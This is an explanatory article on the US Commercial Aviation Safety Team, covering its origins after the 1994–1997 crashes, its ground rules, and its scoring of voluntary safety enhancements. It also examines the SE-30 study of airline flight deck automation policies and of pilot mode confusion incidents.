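# The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's voluntary safety enhancements on flight deck automation

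## What is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and why was it formed?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a partnership of US government agencies, airlines, aircraft and engine manufacturers, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Its members study airline accidents and incidents and agree on actions to prevent more of them. Each numbered action is called a safety enhancement and lists the organisations responsible for carrying it out, though they are not legally required to do so. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation and is a member of CAST, reported more than 100 enhancements in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). Some concern flight deck automation (the autopilots and computers that steer an airliner for most of its journey) and what pilots need to know to manage it.

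### The crashes of 1994 to 1997

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people and seriously injured 90. Robert Matthews, an FAA safety analyst and long-standing participant in CAST, gave these figures in *AeroSafety World* (2007), where he wrote of a crisis of public confidence in air travel. In 1996 alone, 380 people died in accidents involving large US airlines, the highest number in 11 years, according to *Aviation Safety and Security* (1997) by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress. Most of them were aboard TWA Flight 800, which crashed off Long Island, or ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades.

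President Clinton responded in the summer of 1996 by setting up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the US rate at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. The commissioners did not find that flying had become dangerous, but they worried that the rate, after falling steeply between 1950 and 1970, had stayed flat for two decades while traffic kept growing. The General Accounting Office later calculated in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that, at a constant rate, growing traffic would raise the US average from six fatal commercial accidents a year in the mid-1990s to nine a year by 2007.

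In February 1997, the commission therefore asked government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate by a factor of five, or 80 percent, within ten years. It said it thought this was possible because safety experts at the FAA and at NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, were confident it could be done.

The commission cared as much about the method as the target. It wanted government to set goals and then work with companies on the best way to reach them, and it expected a move away from prescriptive regulation to bring results sooner. Its main example was Boeing's plan to modify the rudders on hundreds of 737s without waiting for a government order. This is a weaker example of voluntary action than it seems. According to the FAA's own chronology, Gore announced on the same day in January 1997 that the agency would require operators to fit the new rudder parts, and the FAA published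 proposed orders to that effect in March. The commission also expected some companies to refuse to be partners, and wrote that the government should use its full authority to enforce the law against them.

A second commission, created by Congress and chaired by former congressman Norman Mineta, reported in December 1997. It also urged the FAA and industry to write a joint safety plan, with measures and milestones to check progress. In April 1998 the FAA announced Safer Skies, a programme to concentrate its resources on the most common causes of fatal accidents. Three steering committees ran it, one each for commercial aviation, general aviation (mostly private flying) and cabin safety. The commercial committee took on six problems, including loss of control in flight, in which the crew fails to keep or regain control of the aircraft. The GAO calculated that these six problems accounted for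 about 79 percent of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. Safer Skies was only partly voluntary, since it included mandatory equipment and training to stop pilots from flying airworthy aircraft into the ground.

### Why some sources say 1997 and others 1998

CAST took charge of the commercial part of this work, but accounts differ on when it began. The FAA and the aviation safety library SKYbrary, in its article *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, date the team to 1997, while ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, dates it to 1998. A simple explanation comes from William Bozin, a safety director at the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, who wrote while CAST's first projects were still under way.

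According to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, the Air Transport Association, Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association founded an Industry Safety Strategy Team in January 1997. They deliberately left the government out at first. Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and the big engine makers soon joined, and the group published a safety agenda that December. Early in 1998 it began meeting with the FAA to merge their efforts, and renamed itself the Commercial Aviation Safety Strategy Team. By the middle of that year, the participants had dropped the idea of two cooperating groups and created a single body, CAST, with government and industry as equal partners. CAST adopted a charter and elected its first co-chairs that autumn.

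Matthews remembered CAST directing its first accident study in the autumn of 1997, months before CAST existed by Bozin's account. Both men date the finished study to late 1998, so most likely the collaboration began in 1997 under the predecessor group and CAST inherited the study when it was formed in 1998.

Industry had set its priorities before the government joined, and the commercial and cabin parts of Safer Skies closely matched them. Bozin acknowledged that this was no coincidence. The airlines and manufacturers that later volunteered for safety enhancements had helped choose the problems from the start.

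### Members and ground rules

Bozin lists nine industry organizations among the first members: the trade associations for large airlines, regional airlines and aerospace manufacturers; Airbus, Boeing and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, which also represented General Electric; two pilots' unions; and the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. The government members were the FAA, NASA, the Department of Defense and the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators. By 2007, the air traffic controllers' union had gone from observer to member, and Transport Canada and the international federation of pilots' associations had joined. The flight attendants' union was an observer. Neither the original list nor the 2007 list includes the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents and recommends remedies, or any group that represents passengers.

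CAST's formal goal in 1998 was to cut the fatal accident rate of US carriers operating under Part 121 by 80 percent by 2007, and to help lower the rate elsewhere. Part 121 is the set of federal rules for scheduled airlines and large cargo carriers.

The team has two co-chairs, one from industry and one from government. Senior airline staff have held the industry seat, and people sometimes move between the two sides. Hank Krakowski, a United Airlines executive, had been co-chair shortly before he became the FAA's chief operating officer in October 2007 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007).

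The members agreed early on that each organisation would send to the executive committee a senior official with the authority to commit it to specific actions. The official may need to consult colleagues first, but after that the other members can expect action. A Boeing or FAA representative who agrees to an enhancement has therefore, in principle, also agreed to find the staff and money for it. Without this rule, the partnership would be making recommendations to people who had not taken part in its discussions.

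CAST makes decisions by consensus, and once members agree, all of them are supposed to support the decision, including any who argued against it. The GAO found in 2000 that the commercial and general aviation committees both sought every participant's commitment to carry out and pay for an action before giving final approval. It also found that some participants doubted the FAA would honour its share, although this scepticism was strongest in general aviation. Because a measure that would be expensive for a powerful member needs that member's consent, CAST adopts only enhancements that everyone can accept. It also screens proposals for cost and practicality, and one of its tests, as Matthews described them in AeroSafety World, is whether a measure can go ahead without a lengthy regulatory process.

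CAST keeps both discussions and data confidential. Representatives may raise any issue and expect the opinions they express to stay private. A member that brings sensitive data to CAST still owns it, and nobody may pass it on without that member's agreement. Airlines hold records of their own pilots' mistakes that would embarrass them in the press and hurt them in court, so they would probably not share those records without these protections. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check CAST's analysis against the underlying data.

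The last ground rule is that CAST remains strictly voluntary, with no inspectors and no penalties. Matthews explained this in terms of professional duty, saying that safety professionals ought to act if the data show a risk their organisation can reduce.

That independence from enforcement has weakened. Since March 2018, the FAA has required every scheduled US airline to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and dealing with hazards. An airline can still turn down a particular enhancement, but inspectors check whether it has used this process to consider the risks that CAST identified, and the FAA may increase its surveillance of an airline that has not.

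CAST adopted a new charter in 2011 that aimed to halve the remaining fatality risk between 2010 and 2025, Ken Hylander of Delta Air Lines, then an industry co-chair, told AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2011). Fatality risk is CAST's own measure of harm, which weights each accident by its severity and relates the total to the number of flights. It fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016). In June 2024 government and industry placed CAST and its sister teams for general aviation and helicopters under a new umbrella body, according to the FAA's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2025). CAST is now often called USCAST as a result. The umbrella body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, still describes safety enhancements as voluntary in its *USAST Newsfeed*.

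### Four ways to ask an airline to change

CAST's safety enhancements are voluntary, but they are easy to mistake for FAA requirements, partly because the FAA helps write them. Suppose accident studies show crews skipping a checklist before landing. The FAA or CAST could respond in four different ways.

The FAA could make a binding rule that every Part 121 airline must train its crews to complete the checklist. It can fine an airline that breaks a rule or take away its right to operate. To make a rule, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and justify the cost, which can take years. For faults in a particular aircraft type, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which is also binding but faster. It used one in January 1997 to make 737 operators adopt procedures for regaining control after an uncommanded roll.

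An advisory circular is guidance and is not itself binding. The FAA would use it to describe a good way to design and teach the checklist, perhaps with sample wording. Where a rule already exists, an airline that follows the circular can expect the FAA to accept its method, but the airline may propose another method that satisfies the rule.

The FAA can also issue a safety alert, a short notice that warns airlines of a hazard and recommends a response. An alert is much quicker to issue than a rule and much narrower than a circular. Airlines do not have to follow the recommendation.

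A safety enhancement differs from all of these because it is an agreement among CAST's members, not an act of the regulator. The airlines' association might agree to promote the checklist, the manufacturers to revise their manuals and the FAA to publish a circular, each by a certain date. The FAA has issued advisory circulars in response to CAST's recommendations. When an enhancement leads to an FAA document, airlines have no legal obligation beyond what that document imposes, and advisory circulars are not legally binding.

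### What the automation does

An autopilot moves the control surfaces on an airliner's wings and tail to hold a target, such as a heading, a height or a path down to the runway. The autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold a speed or a set level of thrust. Pilots can select the targets on a panel in front of them or let the flight management system set them. This computer stores the route and calculates the path, heights and speeds along it.

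The autopilot and the autothrottle each have modes that determine which target they follow and which control they use to follow it. In one type of descent, the autopilot holds a fixed downward path while the autothrottle varies the thrust to keep the speed steady. In another, thrust stays at idle and the autopilot keeps the speed steady by raising or lowering the nose. The two can feel much alike to the pilot. But if a pilot in the idle descent switches off the autopilot and levels the aircraft by hand, on some types the thrust may remain at idle with nothing maintaining the speed.

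Pilots make some mode changes by pressing a button. Others happen automatically, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected height. A mode may also be armed, meaning that it will take over once some condition is met. The mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations usually at the top of the main flight display, shows which modes are active and which are armed. Mode awareness means that the pilots know which modes are active or armed and what those modes will do next. Mode confusion occurs when the automation is doing something other than what the pilots think it is doing.

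The danger often lies in the aircraft's energy state, its combination of speed, height and thrust. A slow aircraft can dive to regain speed if it has enough height. Close to the ground it has to rely on thrust, and jet engines at idle need several seconds to build up power.

A crash at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 shows how such a mismatch can develop. The co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which adds thrust and makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. The autopilot then engaged in that mode while the crew, still trying to land, pushed the control column forward. On that aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which kept adjusting the tail to raise the nose. When the crew gave up the landing, the aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and stalled, and 264 people died in the crash.

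The crash led the FAA to study automation on Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker aircraft. In *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the FAA team reported weaknesses in mode awareness and in awareness of low energy states, to varying degrees, across all the aircraft it examined. The team called for changes to design, training, procedures and regulatory standards together, because it expected that addressing any one problem in isolation would fail.

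Airbus, Boeing, the Air Transport Association and both pilots' unions that later joined CAST had contributed to that study. The industry group's safety agenda, published in December 1997, listed the interface between flight crews and the automated cockpit among the human factors problems to work on.

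## How does the team turn accident reports into a ranked plan of action?

CAST assigns each type of accident to three teams of experts in turn. An analysis team (Joint Safety Analysis Team, or JSAT) studies past accidents and proposes interventions to prevent similar ones. An implementation team (Joint Safety Implementation Team, or JSIT) decides which interventions are practical and combines them into safety enhancements. A measurement team (Joint Implementation Measurement Data Analysis Team, or JIMDAT) then estimates how much risk each enhancement would remove, so that CAST can compare, for example, a training course with a new cockpit display.

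The analysis and implementation teams disband when they finish a study, but the measurement team is permanent. Matthews wrote in AeroSafety World that CAST expected projects from successive studies to compete for the same money and staff, so it added the measurement team.

This process took more than three years for loss of control in flight. CAST set up the analysis team in September 1999 and accepted its report, with 292 possible interventions, in December 2000. The implementation team consolidated the strongest of them into eleven topics. Five concerned the design of new aircraft, including their autoflight systems and displays. Four concerned airline policies and procedures. The other two concerned training, one in human factors and automation and the other in advanced manoeuvres (avoiding and recovering from stalls and other upsets). Several of the resulting implementation plans are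 dated February 2003.

### From an accident report to a rating

An analysis team first breaks each accident down into a sequence of events. It picks out the events that contributed to the accident, such as an equipment failure, a poor decision or a skipped procedure, and writes down why each one mattered. CAST's first analysis team worked from ten reports of accidents in which crews flew airworthy aircraft into the ground, and it could list problems that the official investigators had not explicitly noted. An analysis team then rewords each problem in general terms, so that it applies to other flights, and proposes interventions.

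The 1994 Nagoya crash, in which the crew struggled against an autopilot in go-around mode, illustrates two general problems. First, crews may not recognise which autoflight mode is active. An analysis team might propose better training or a more conspicuous mode display. Second, the autopilot can work against the pilot's inputs. The team might propose an autopilot that the pilot can override by pushing hard enough. A single accident can therefore support both training and design remedies, and CAST needs a way to choose between them.

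It does this with ratings from 0 to 6 on three factors. Power is how important the problem was in the accident and how far the intervention would have fixed it. Confidence is how strongly the team believes that people and equipment would perform as expected once the intervention was in place. Applicability is how often the problem is likely to recur in future flights. The formula appears in the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *Loss of Control, Approach and Landing, Final Report* (2012), by CAST's sister team for private flying, which adopted the same method:

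Overall effectiveness = power × (confidence ÷ 6) × (applicability ÷ 6)

The overall score also runs from 0 to 6, but because the formula multiplies the ratings, middling ratings produce a much lower score. An intervention rated 4 on every factor scores 1.8, and one rated 5 on every factor scores 3.5. When CAST applied the method to approach and landing accidents, the implementation team coloured scores below 2 red and scores above 3 green, so raising every rating from 4 to 5 was enough to move an intervention from the bottom band to the top.

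Because small differences in the ratings matter so much, the raters need to mean the same thing by each factor, and at first they did not. According to the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee, CAST's early teams sometimes used power to rate the importance of the problem and sometimes the strength of the remedy. A weak remedy for a serious problem could therefore get a high score. After the approach and landing study, CAST split power into two ratings, one for the problem and one for the remedy, and then combined them. The loss-of-control team began work the month CAST accepted the approach and landing analysis, so it was probably among the first to use the split rating.

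The ratings are expert opinions, and the experts had little measured evidence to draw on when they rated training. Shappell and Wiegmann (2006), in *Developing a Methodology for Assessing Safety Programs Targeting Human Error in Aviation*, summarised the FAA's studies of crew error from 1990 to 2002. The percentage of accidents involving each type of error had stayed roughly stable, and they saw little evidence that earlier safety programmes had reduced any particular type. This suggests that nobody could say with much precision how well such training would work. It does not show that CAST's training failed, because the number of accidents could have fallen while the percentages stayed stable, and the data end before the loss-of-control plans of 2003.

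### Six tests of feasibility

An intervention that would prevent many accidents may still be too expensive or too slow. The implementation team therefore rates each one from 1 to 3 on six criteria and takes the average. The general aviation committee defined the top and bottom ratings as follows.

| Criterion | Rating of 3 | Rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Technology is already available | Needs major development |
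| Financial | Costs less than $100 million | Costs more than $250 million |
| Operational | Minimal change to operations | Major change to operations |
| Schedule | Fully in place within two years | Takes longer than five years |
| Regulatory | Needs no change of policy | Needs a change to the rules |
| Sociological | Has political support | Faces political opposition |

An intervention that needs new guidance but no new rule gets a 2 on the regulatory criterion. Matthews described the sociological criterion a little differently, as whether the public would accept the intervention.

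The team multiplies average feasibility by overall effectiveness and sets a cutoff for the resulting score. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) uses a cutoff of 5.1 out of a possible 18.

The regulatory criterion makes it harder for a proposed rule to make the cutoff. For example, a training measure with an effectiveness of 2.0 that needs no policy change might get 3 on the technical, financial, schedule and regulatory criteria and 2 on the others. Its average feasibility would be 2.67 and its combined score 5.3, just above the cutoff. If the same training required a new rule, the regulatory rating would drop to 1 and the combined score to 4.7, below the cutoff. If making the rule took three years, the schedule rating would also drop, for largely the same reason, and the combined score would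 be 4.3.

Airlines must obey a rule, which could offset this disadvantage. In principle, the analysis team could account for this by giving a rule a higher confidence rating. But the team rates effectiveness before the implementation team has decided how to put the measure into practice, so it may not know whether the measure will be required or only recommended.

This bias mostly affects borderline cases. The regulatory criterion can change average feasibility by at most a third of a point, and an intervention with an effectiveness of 3.0 would have passed comfortably in this example even if it required slow rulemaking. Delay also mattered to CAST because it had less than ten years to meet its target. The loss-of-control team still recommended new regulations for autopilots, and even its plan for voluntary training included a request that the FAA revise Part 121.

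### From 192 ideas to five projects

In the approach and landing study, the analysis team proposed 192 interventions, and the implementation team sorted them into 20 projects by theme. Thirteen projects contained at least one intervention above the cutoff. Earlier CAST projects or FAA programmes already covered six of these, which left seven. The team folded the project on standard operating procedures into others and recommended more research on another, which would monitor the condition of aircraft components. That left five projects for CAST to approve, covering aircraft design, crew training, cockpit equipment, maintenance, and airline safety policies.

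Training in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate and share tasks, fell below the cutoff in 2001. It returned in CAST's second loss-of-control study, which looked at crews who lost track of their aircraft's attitude or energy state. CAST's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) lists better crew resource management training among eleven new enhancements. The training's rank depended on which accidents the experts studied and how they rated them.

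The cutoff is partly a matter of judgement. The 2014 team chose 4.7, which kept 81 interventions. It saw a natural gap in the ranking there, but it also wanted a reasonable balance between design, training and airline operations, and a pass rate similar to that of earlier teams. It then checked that its members understood the remaining interventions and agreed with their scores.

Some of these experts work for companies that would have to pay for the measures. Airbus, Boeing, Southwest Airlines and Federal Express had members on the 2014 implementation team, whose three subteams set feasibility ratings by consensus. A manufacturer knows better than an outsider how hard it would be to change its aircraft, but it also has an interest in rating an expensive change as difficult.

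Dividing the work between two teams helps prevent this, because a team that rates only effectiveness has less reason to think about cost. CAST has since stopped dividing the work this way. Every later study in SKYbrary's *CAST Reports*, from runway excursions in 2015 to go-arounds in 2022, came from a single joint analysis and implementation team.

For each surviving project, the implementation team writes a plan with specific outputs, deadlines and costs. One organisation oversees the project, and a lead organisation for each output reports progress to it. CAST approves an outline before the team works out the details, and gives final approval once its members have confirmed their resources. The timetable starts at final approval. The advanced manoeuvres plan, for example, allowed 36 months from then.

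### Why a 2007 deadline favoured training

Effectiveness ratings can rank ideas within one study, but CAST also needed to compare projects from different studies, so the measurement team used a common set of accidents. The set initially covered 1987 to 1996 and included fatal accidents and accidents that destroyed an aircraft without killing anyone. The team gave each accident a severity score and estimated how much each enhancement would have reduced the risk of that accident. An enhancement scored well if it would have helped prevent many accidents or a few very deadly ones.

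Three of the loss-of-control plans show what happened when CAST combined these scores with a deadline: the Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Training* (2003), on advanced manoeuvres, and its *Implementation Plan for Autoflight Features in New Airplane Designs* (2003) and *Implementation Plan for Display and Alerting Features in New Airplane Designs* (2003). Each enhancement has separate scores for 2007, 2020 and full adoption.

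| Safety enhancement | 2007 | 2020 | Full adoption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-31, advanced manoeuvres training | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | $0.5 million and 3 person-years |
| SE-32, autoflight design | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.4 | $0.2 million |
| SE-34, displays and alerts | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.2 | $6.7 million |

The scores have no stated unit, but they are most likely percentages of total fatality risk, because a CAST chart in AeroSafety World shows the percentage of risk that the whole plan would eliminate at the "2007 implementation level" and the "2020 implementation level". If so, the team expected advanced manoeuvres training alone to remove 13 percent of the fatality risk in its accident data.

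Training has the same score in every column because the team assumed, optimistically, that all Part 121 airlines could adopt it by 2007. In the same plan, the team warned that airlines and FAA inspectors might ignore the training material, and that airlines might reject its cost. The 2007 score is therefore better understood as the most the training could achieve than as a forecast.

The design enhancements score zero for 2007 because they apply only to new aircraft designs. The team allowed about four years to amend the rules and guidance, and manufacturers would then still have to design the aircraft and airlines would have to buy them. Bozin made a similar point when CAST was starting out, writing that a large share of the aircraft that would be flying in 2007 already existed and most of the rest were being designed.

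Even in 2020, each of the two design enhancements has only about a fifth of its full score. The fraction is almost the same for both, so the team probably used a single estimate of how quickly new designs would replace old ones. At full adoption, the two design scores add up to 13.6, slightly more than the score for training. The team therefore judged design and training roughly equal in the long run, although for the 2007 deadline it gave training 13 points and design zero.

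Adding the two design scores together overstates their combined effect, because both enhancements might prevent the same accident. Suppose training alone would have given a crew a 50 percent chance of avoiding a crash, and a better display alone a 40 percent chance. If the two work independently, the display matters only in the half of cases where training fails, so the combined chance is 70 percent, not 90. The overlap also makes it hard to divide credit between them, because the display adds 40 percentage points if CAST counts it first but only 20 if CAST counts the training first.

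Accident investigators do not have CAST's deadline or feasibility scores, and their recommendations have a different balance between equipment changes and training. Shappell and Wiegmann sorted 872 recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board made after commercial accidents between 1998 and 2004. About 23 percent called for changes to the design or repair of equipment, and 11 percent called for training. The comparison is rough because the board also investigates mechanical failures that pilot training could not prevent.

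Training kept its advantage over design changes after the 2007 deadline. In 2014, the airplane state awareness team expected most of the risk reduction over the next two decades to come from training and airline operations, with the benefit of better designs growing slowly. Rosenkrans (2015) reported for the Flight Safety Foundation that some of the technologies the team selected might not be in wide use until 2035. Better designs seem to have no value under a short deadline, and even under a long one CAST has to wait for airlines to replace their aircraft.

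### Does the plan pay for itself?

The measurement team also estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per Part 121 flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, Matthews reported in AeroSafety World. The team expected CAST's plan to cut the average to $32, saving more than $670 million a year.

The plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years, or about $42 million a year, which is less than $4 per flight. Once the plan was fully in effect, one year's savings would exceed its entire cost. Even if it delivered only a tenth of the projected savings, it would roughly pay for itself.

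Matthews wrote that the plan would reduce risk by 73 percent, but a fall in cost from $90 to $32 is only 64 percent. Matthews did not explain the gap. The two percentages may measure different things, since the cost of an accident need not rise in proportion to its severity score. The gap makes little difference to the conclusion, because the savings are based on the smaller percentage. Both percentages are projections from expert scores, not counts of accidents that the plan prevented.

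A more serious uncertainty is what the costs include. The advanced manoeuvres plan gives a total of about $500,000 and three person-years, nearly all of it for collecting training material and for research on simulators. For the training itself, the team wrote only that the cost would vary with the number of crews, aircraft and aircraft types. Yet the instructors, simulator sessions and paid hours for thousands of pilots were probably the most expensive part.

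Matthews did not break down the $540 million, so it is unclear whether it includes such expenses. If it doesn't, those expenses would have to exceed $630 million a year to cancel the projected savings. A larger problem is that the projected savings depend on the same expert scores as the ranking, so they are too high if the experts overestimated what training could do.

The 2014 team made a similar calculation for its eleven enhancements. It valued each life at $9.1 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure, and put the cost of one crash with no survivors at about $1 billion. It estimated that the benefits would be six to ten times the costs. To be cautious, it used the highest cost estimates participants supplied and assumed that every company would pay in full, even though some were already doing part of the work. Its ratio is well below the 16 to one that the 2007 figures imply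 for a typical year, perhaps in part because fewer accidents were left to prevent.

### From accidents to incidents

All these scores are based on a small number of events. CAST's first analysis team studied 10 accidents, and the airplane state awareness team studied 18 accidents and incidents. In samples this small, one unusual crash can change the ranking, especially if it killed many people. The problem grows as flying becomes safer, because each year adds fewer accidents to study.

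CAST had long intended to study incidents as well as accidents, and its runway incursion team was the first to do so. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it should not. The team proposed 22 interventions, which became seven projects. CAST also asked the measurement team to develop a way to find risks in incident data before they caused an accident, including risks that had not appeared in the original accident set. General aviation, by contrast, had 1,259 fatal loss-of-control accidents between 2001 and 2010, and the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee decided in 2011 to keep concentrating on fatal crashes.

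Much of the incident data comes from a shared database called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airliners record their speed, height and many other measurements on every flight, and airlines voluntarily contribute these records. According to ICAO's *CST guidance material*, such programmes apply the same definition of each event to all the data and show users only combined results that do not identify the airline. Without common definitions, two airlines might set different thresholds for a dangerously low speed, for example, and their counts could not be compared.

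In the original method, experts rating applicability had to estimate how often a problem occurs on flights that end safely, because accident reports don't show this. With ASIAS flight data, they can count the occurrences. For example, one of the 2014 enhancements calls for a review of ASIAS data on go-arounds to help find better procedures and training.

Incident data still require judgement. A crash has a known death toll, but someone has to estimate how close a slow approach came to a crash before CAST can weigh it against other risks. Automation incidents are also difficult to assess because flight data can show that an aircraft lost speed while its thrust stayed at idle, but not whether the pilots knew which mode was active or what they expected it to do. CAST has to rely on pilots' reports for that information.

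## What did the team find about airlines' automation policies, and what did it recommend?

For SE-30, CAST's safety enhancement on human factors and automation, a review team read hundreds of pilot reports, its only incident evidence, and compared them with US airlines' automation policies. It published a model policy in August 2008. The policy's main advice was that pilots who do not understand what the automation is doing should stop trying to correct it and fly the aircraft more directly, by hand if necessary.

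### From a training topic to a policy document

SE-30 came out of CAST's first loss-of-control study, which had found mode confusion in several major accidents in the United States and abroad. It began as one of the study's two training topics but eventually produced a policy document. In CAST's implementation plan, *SE30 DIP Rev 1 LOC Human Factors and Automation* (2006), members agreed to encourage Part 121 airlines to adopt common policies on mode awareness and energy state, as suited their operations.

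CAST did not charter the SE-30 review team until late 2005, more than two years after the Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Policies and Procedures* (February 2003), which covers the neighbouring enhancements SE-28 and SE-29. The review team's final report, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), came out after the 2007 deadline for cutting fatal accidents. According to SKYbrary's *SE030* (2022), the airlines' trade association developed and distributed the report.

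A second group was studying cockpit automation more broadly at the same time. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that it was created jointly by CAST and the Performance-Based Operations Aviation Rulemaking Committee (PARC), which advises the FAA. CAST told the SE-30 team to work closely with this group but to limit its own work to mode awareness and mode confusion. PARC (2013) sent the second group's findings to the FAA.

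CAST also told the team to produce a prototype automation policy, or "exemplar", for airlines. CAST had therefore chosen the type of remedy before the team analysed its incidents. Other enhancements from the same study dealt with the design of new aircraft. The SE-30 team could find airlines' policies incomplete or badly worded, but it had little room to conclude that a policy was the wrong remedy.

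### From 1,700 records to 50 incidents

FAA analysts began by searching four databases for key words and phrases. One held the National Transportation Safety Board's accident records, and two held records of accidents, incidents and pilot deviations. The fourth was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots send confidential reports of things that went wrong. The analysts looked for Part 121 flights from 2000 to 2006 on which crews had trouble with the automation, and the team excluded mechanical failures.

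The search produced about 1,700 records. The analysts passed 1,100 of them to the review team, which read each one for relevance and detail and kept 480. All 480 came from the ASRS. The other databases held few suitable records, and most of those were too old or incomplete to use. The team acknowledged that ASRS reports also varied greatly in quality.

Experts from several airlines and two manufacturers then chose 50 of the 480 reports for detailed analysis. They looked for problems with mode awareness or energy state, but did not publish any other criteria. Five of the 50 seem to fall outside the stated period. The ASRS numbers its reports in sequence, and these five have numbers between 265962 and 299148, which probably puts them in the mid-1990s. The other 45 are numbered between 475218 and 678219.

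None of the 50 flights crashed. Most missed an assigned altitude, strayed from their route or flew too fast, and several came close to a stall. The team rated the risk as high in 19 cases, moderate in 13 and low in 18.

### What the airlines' policies contained

US airlines volunteered their written automation policies. The team drew up a list of 51 practices, which it called attributes, and marked which ones appeared in each policy. Across 17 airlines, it marked 245 of 867 possible entries, or 28 percent. One airline's policy contained only two of the practices, and the two fullest policies contained 25 each, just under half.

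| Topic | Practices | Entries marked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 6 | 27 of 102 | 26% |
| Levels of automation | 10 | 56 of 170 | 33% |
| Situational awareness | 7 | 41 of 119 | 34% |
| Communication | 7 | 30 of 119 | 25% |
| Verification | 6 | 29 of 102 | 28% |
| Monitoring | 7 | 20 of 119 | 17% |
| Command, control and workload | 8 | 42 of 136 | 31% |

These percentages are a poor measure of how good an airline's policy is. No airline could sensibly include all 51 practices, because some of them conflict. Three policies called for the highest level of automation that still let pilots keep up their basic flying skills, while one called for the lowest level suitable for the manoeuvre. Four more entries only define numbered levels, from level 1, with everything off, to level 4, with the flight management system steering. An airline that did not number its levels would miss all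 four. An airline may also have put some practices in a different manual.

The table also contains mistakes. The seven monitoring practices have the same labels as the seven situational awareness practices but different marks, and their rows add up to 23, not 20. Someone probably copied the labels by accident, because the team's later analysis uses seven different monitoring practices. The main text mentions 16 airlines where the table has 17, and the team did not explain the difference. The extra airline has little effect on the overall result, since leaving out any one airline would put the share between 27 and 30 percent.

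The most common practice, included in 12 of the 17 policies, was for a well-trained pilot to select the most appropriate level of automation for the circumstances. Only three policies included appreciating the system's limits and possible failures, and only two included a warning against responding to an automation problem out of habit, at the same level of automation. But nine included instructions to intervene when the aircraft was not doing what the pilots wanted and to disengage any system that was not working as expected, so about half the airlines already had something close to the team's eventual advice.

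### The altitude that disappeared

One of the older incidents involved an Airbus descending at night. The crew had clearance to cross a waypoint at 13,000 feet, and the flight management system had the restriction and was on course to meet it. The pilot monitoring, whose job was to check the other pilot's flying, was an instructor training a new captain. He used the descent to discuss the approach, and the two practised setting it up in the computer by selecting a runway approach, changing the selection and then choosing the approach again.

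On that aircraft, changing the runway or approach deleted the altitude restrictions along the arrival route. When the pilots looked up, they had just passed the waypoint and were descending through 17,000 feet. The pilot flying switched off the autothrottle, pushed the nose down and extended the speed brakes. Traffic was light and there was no conflict with another aircraft.

The modes had not changed, and the mode annunciator had shown them correctly throughout. But one of the targets had disappeared, so a crew that checked only the modes would have found nothing wrong. The instructor wrote that he constantly warned new pilots about this trap. He wanted Airbus to change the software, though he accepted that someone should have been watching the aircraft.

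The review team concluded that the crew lost track of the arrival because they had turned their attention to the approach. It faulted them for their mode awareness and for leaving nobody to monitor the flight path. It credited them with choosing the most appropriate level of automation, which was the most common instruction in the airlines' policies, but they still missed their altitude by thousands of feet.

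### How the crews scored

The team scored all 50 incidents in what it called a gap analysis. For each incident, the team marked whether the crew had followed each practice, had not followed it, or had no occasion to. It calculated each practice's success rate by dividing the number of crews who followed the practice by the number to whom it applied.

| Practice | Yes | No | Not applicable | Success rate |
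|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciate the automation's limits and failures | 1 | 33 | 16 | 3% |
| Interact correctly with the automation | 3 | 39 | 8 | 7% |
| Maintain situational and mode awareness | 5 | 39 | 6 | 11% |
| Check that the aircraft performs as expected | 7 | 41 | 2 | 15% |
| Select the most appropriate level of automation | 8 | 28 | 14 | 22% |
| Keep at least one pilot watching the flight path | 14 | 23 | 13 | 38% |
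| Intervene, and revert to a lower level | 17 | 25 | 8 | 40% |
| Designate one pilot to control in abnormal conditions | 1 | 1 | 48 | 50% |

Crews had a success rate of only 7 percent for interacting correctly with the automation, and in all three incidents where they succeeded, the team suspected the software. In two of them, Airbus A319s had climbed unexpectedly as their crews set up the approach. In the third, both pilots' flight management displays on a Boeing 737 had gone blank, and a waypoint had disappeared from the route. The raters seem to have given a crew credit for correct interaction only when they could blame the equipment, in which case the score mostly reflects how the team assigned blame.

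The 40 percent figure for intervening has a different problem: the sample leaves out most of the successes. Crews who intervened early enough to avoid any deviation would have had little to report. The seventeen crews in the sample who intervened did what the team would later recommend. Many of them acted after the deviation had begun and probably kept it from getting worse, so their reports don't show that intervening failed.

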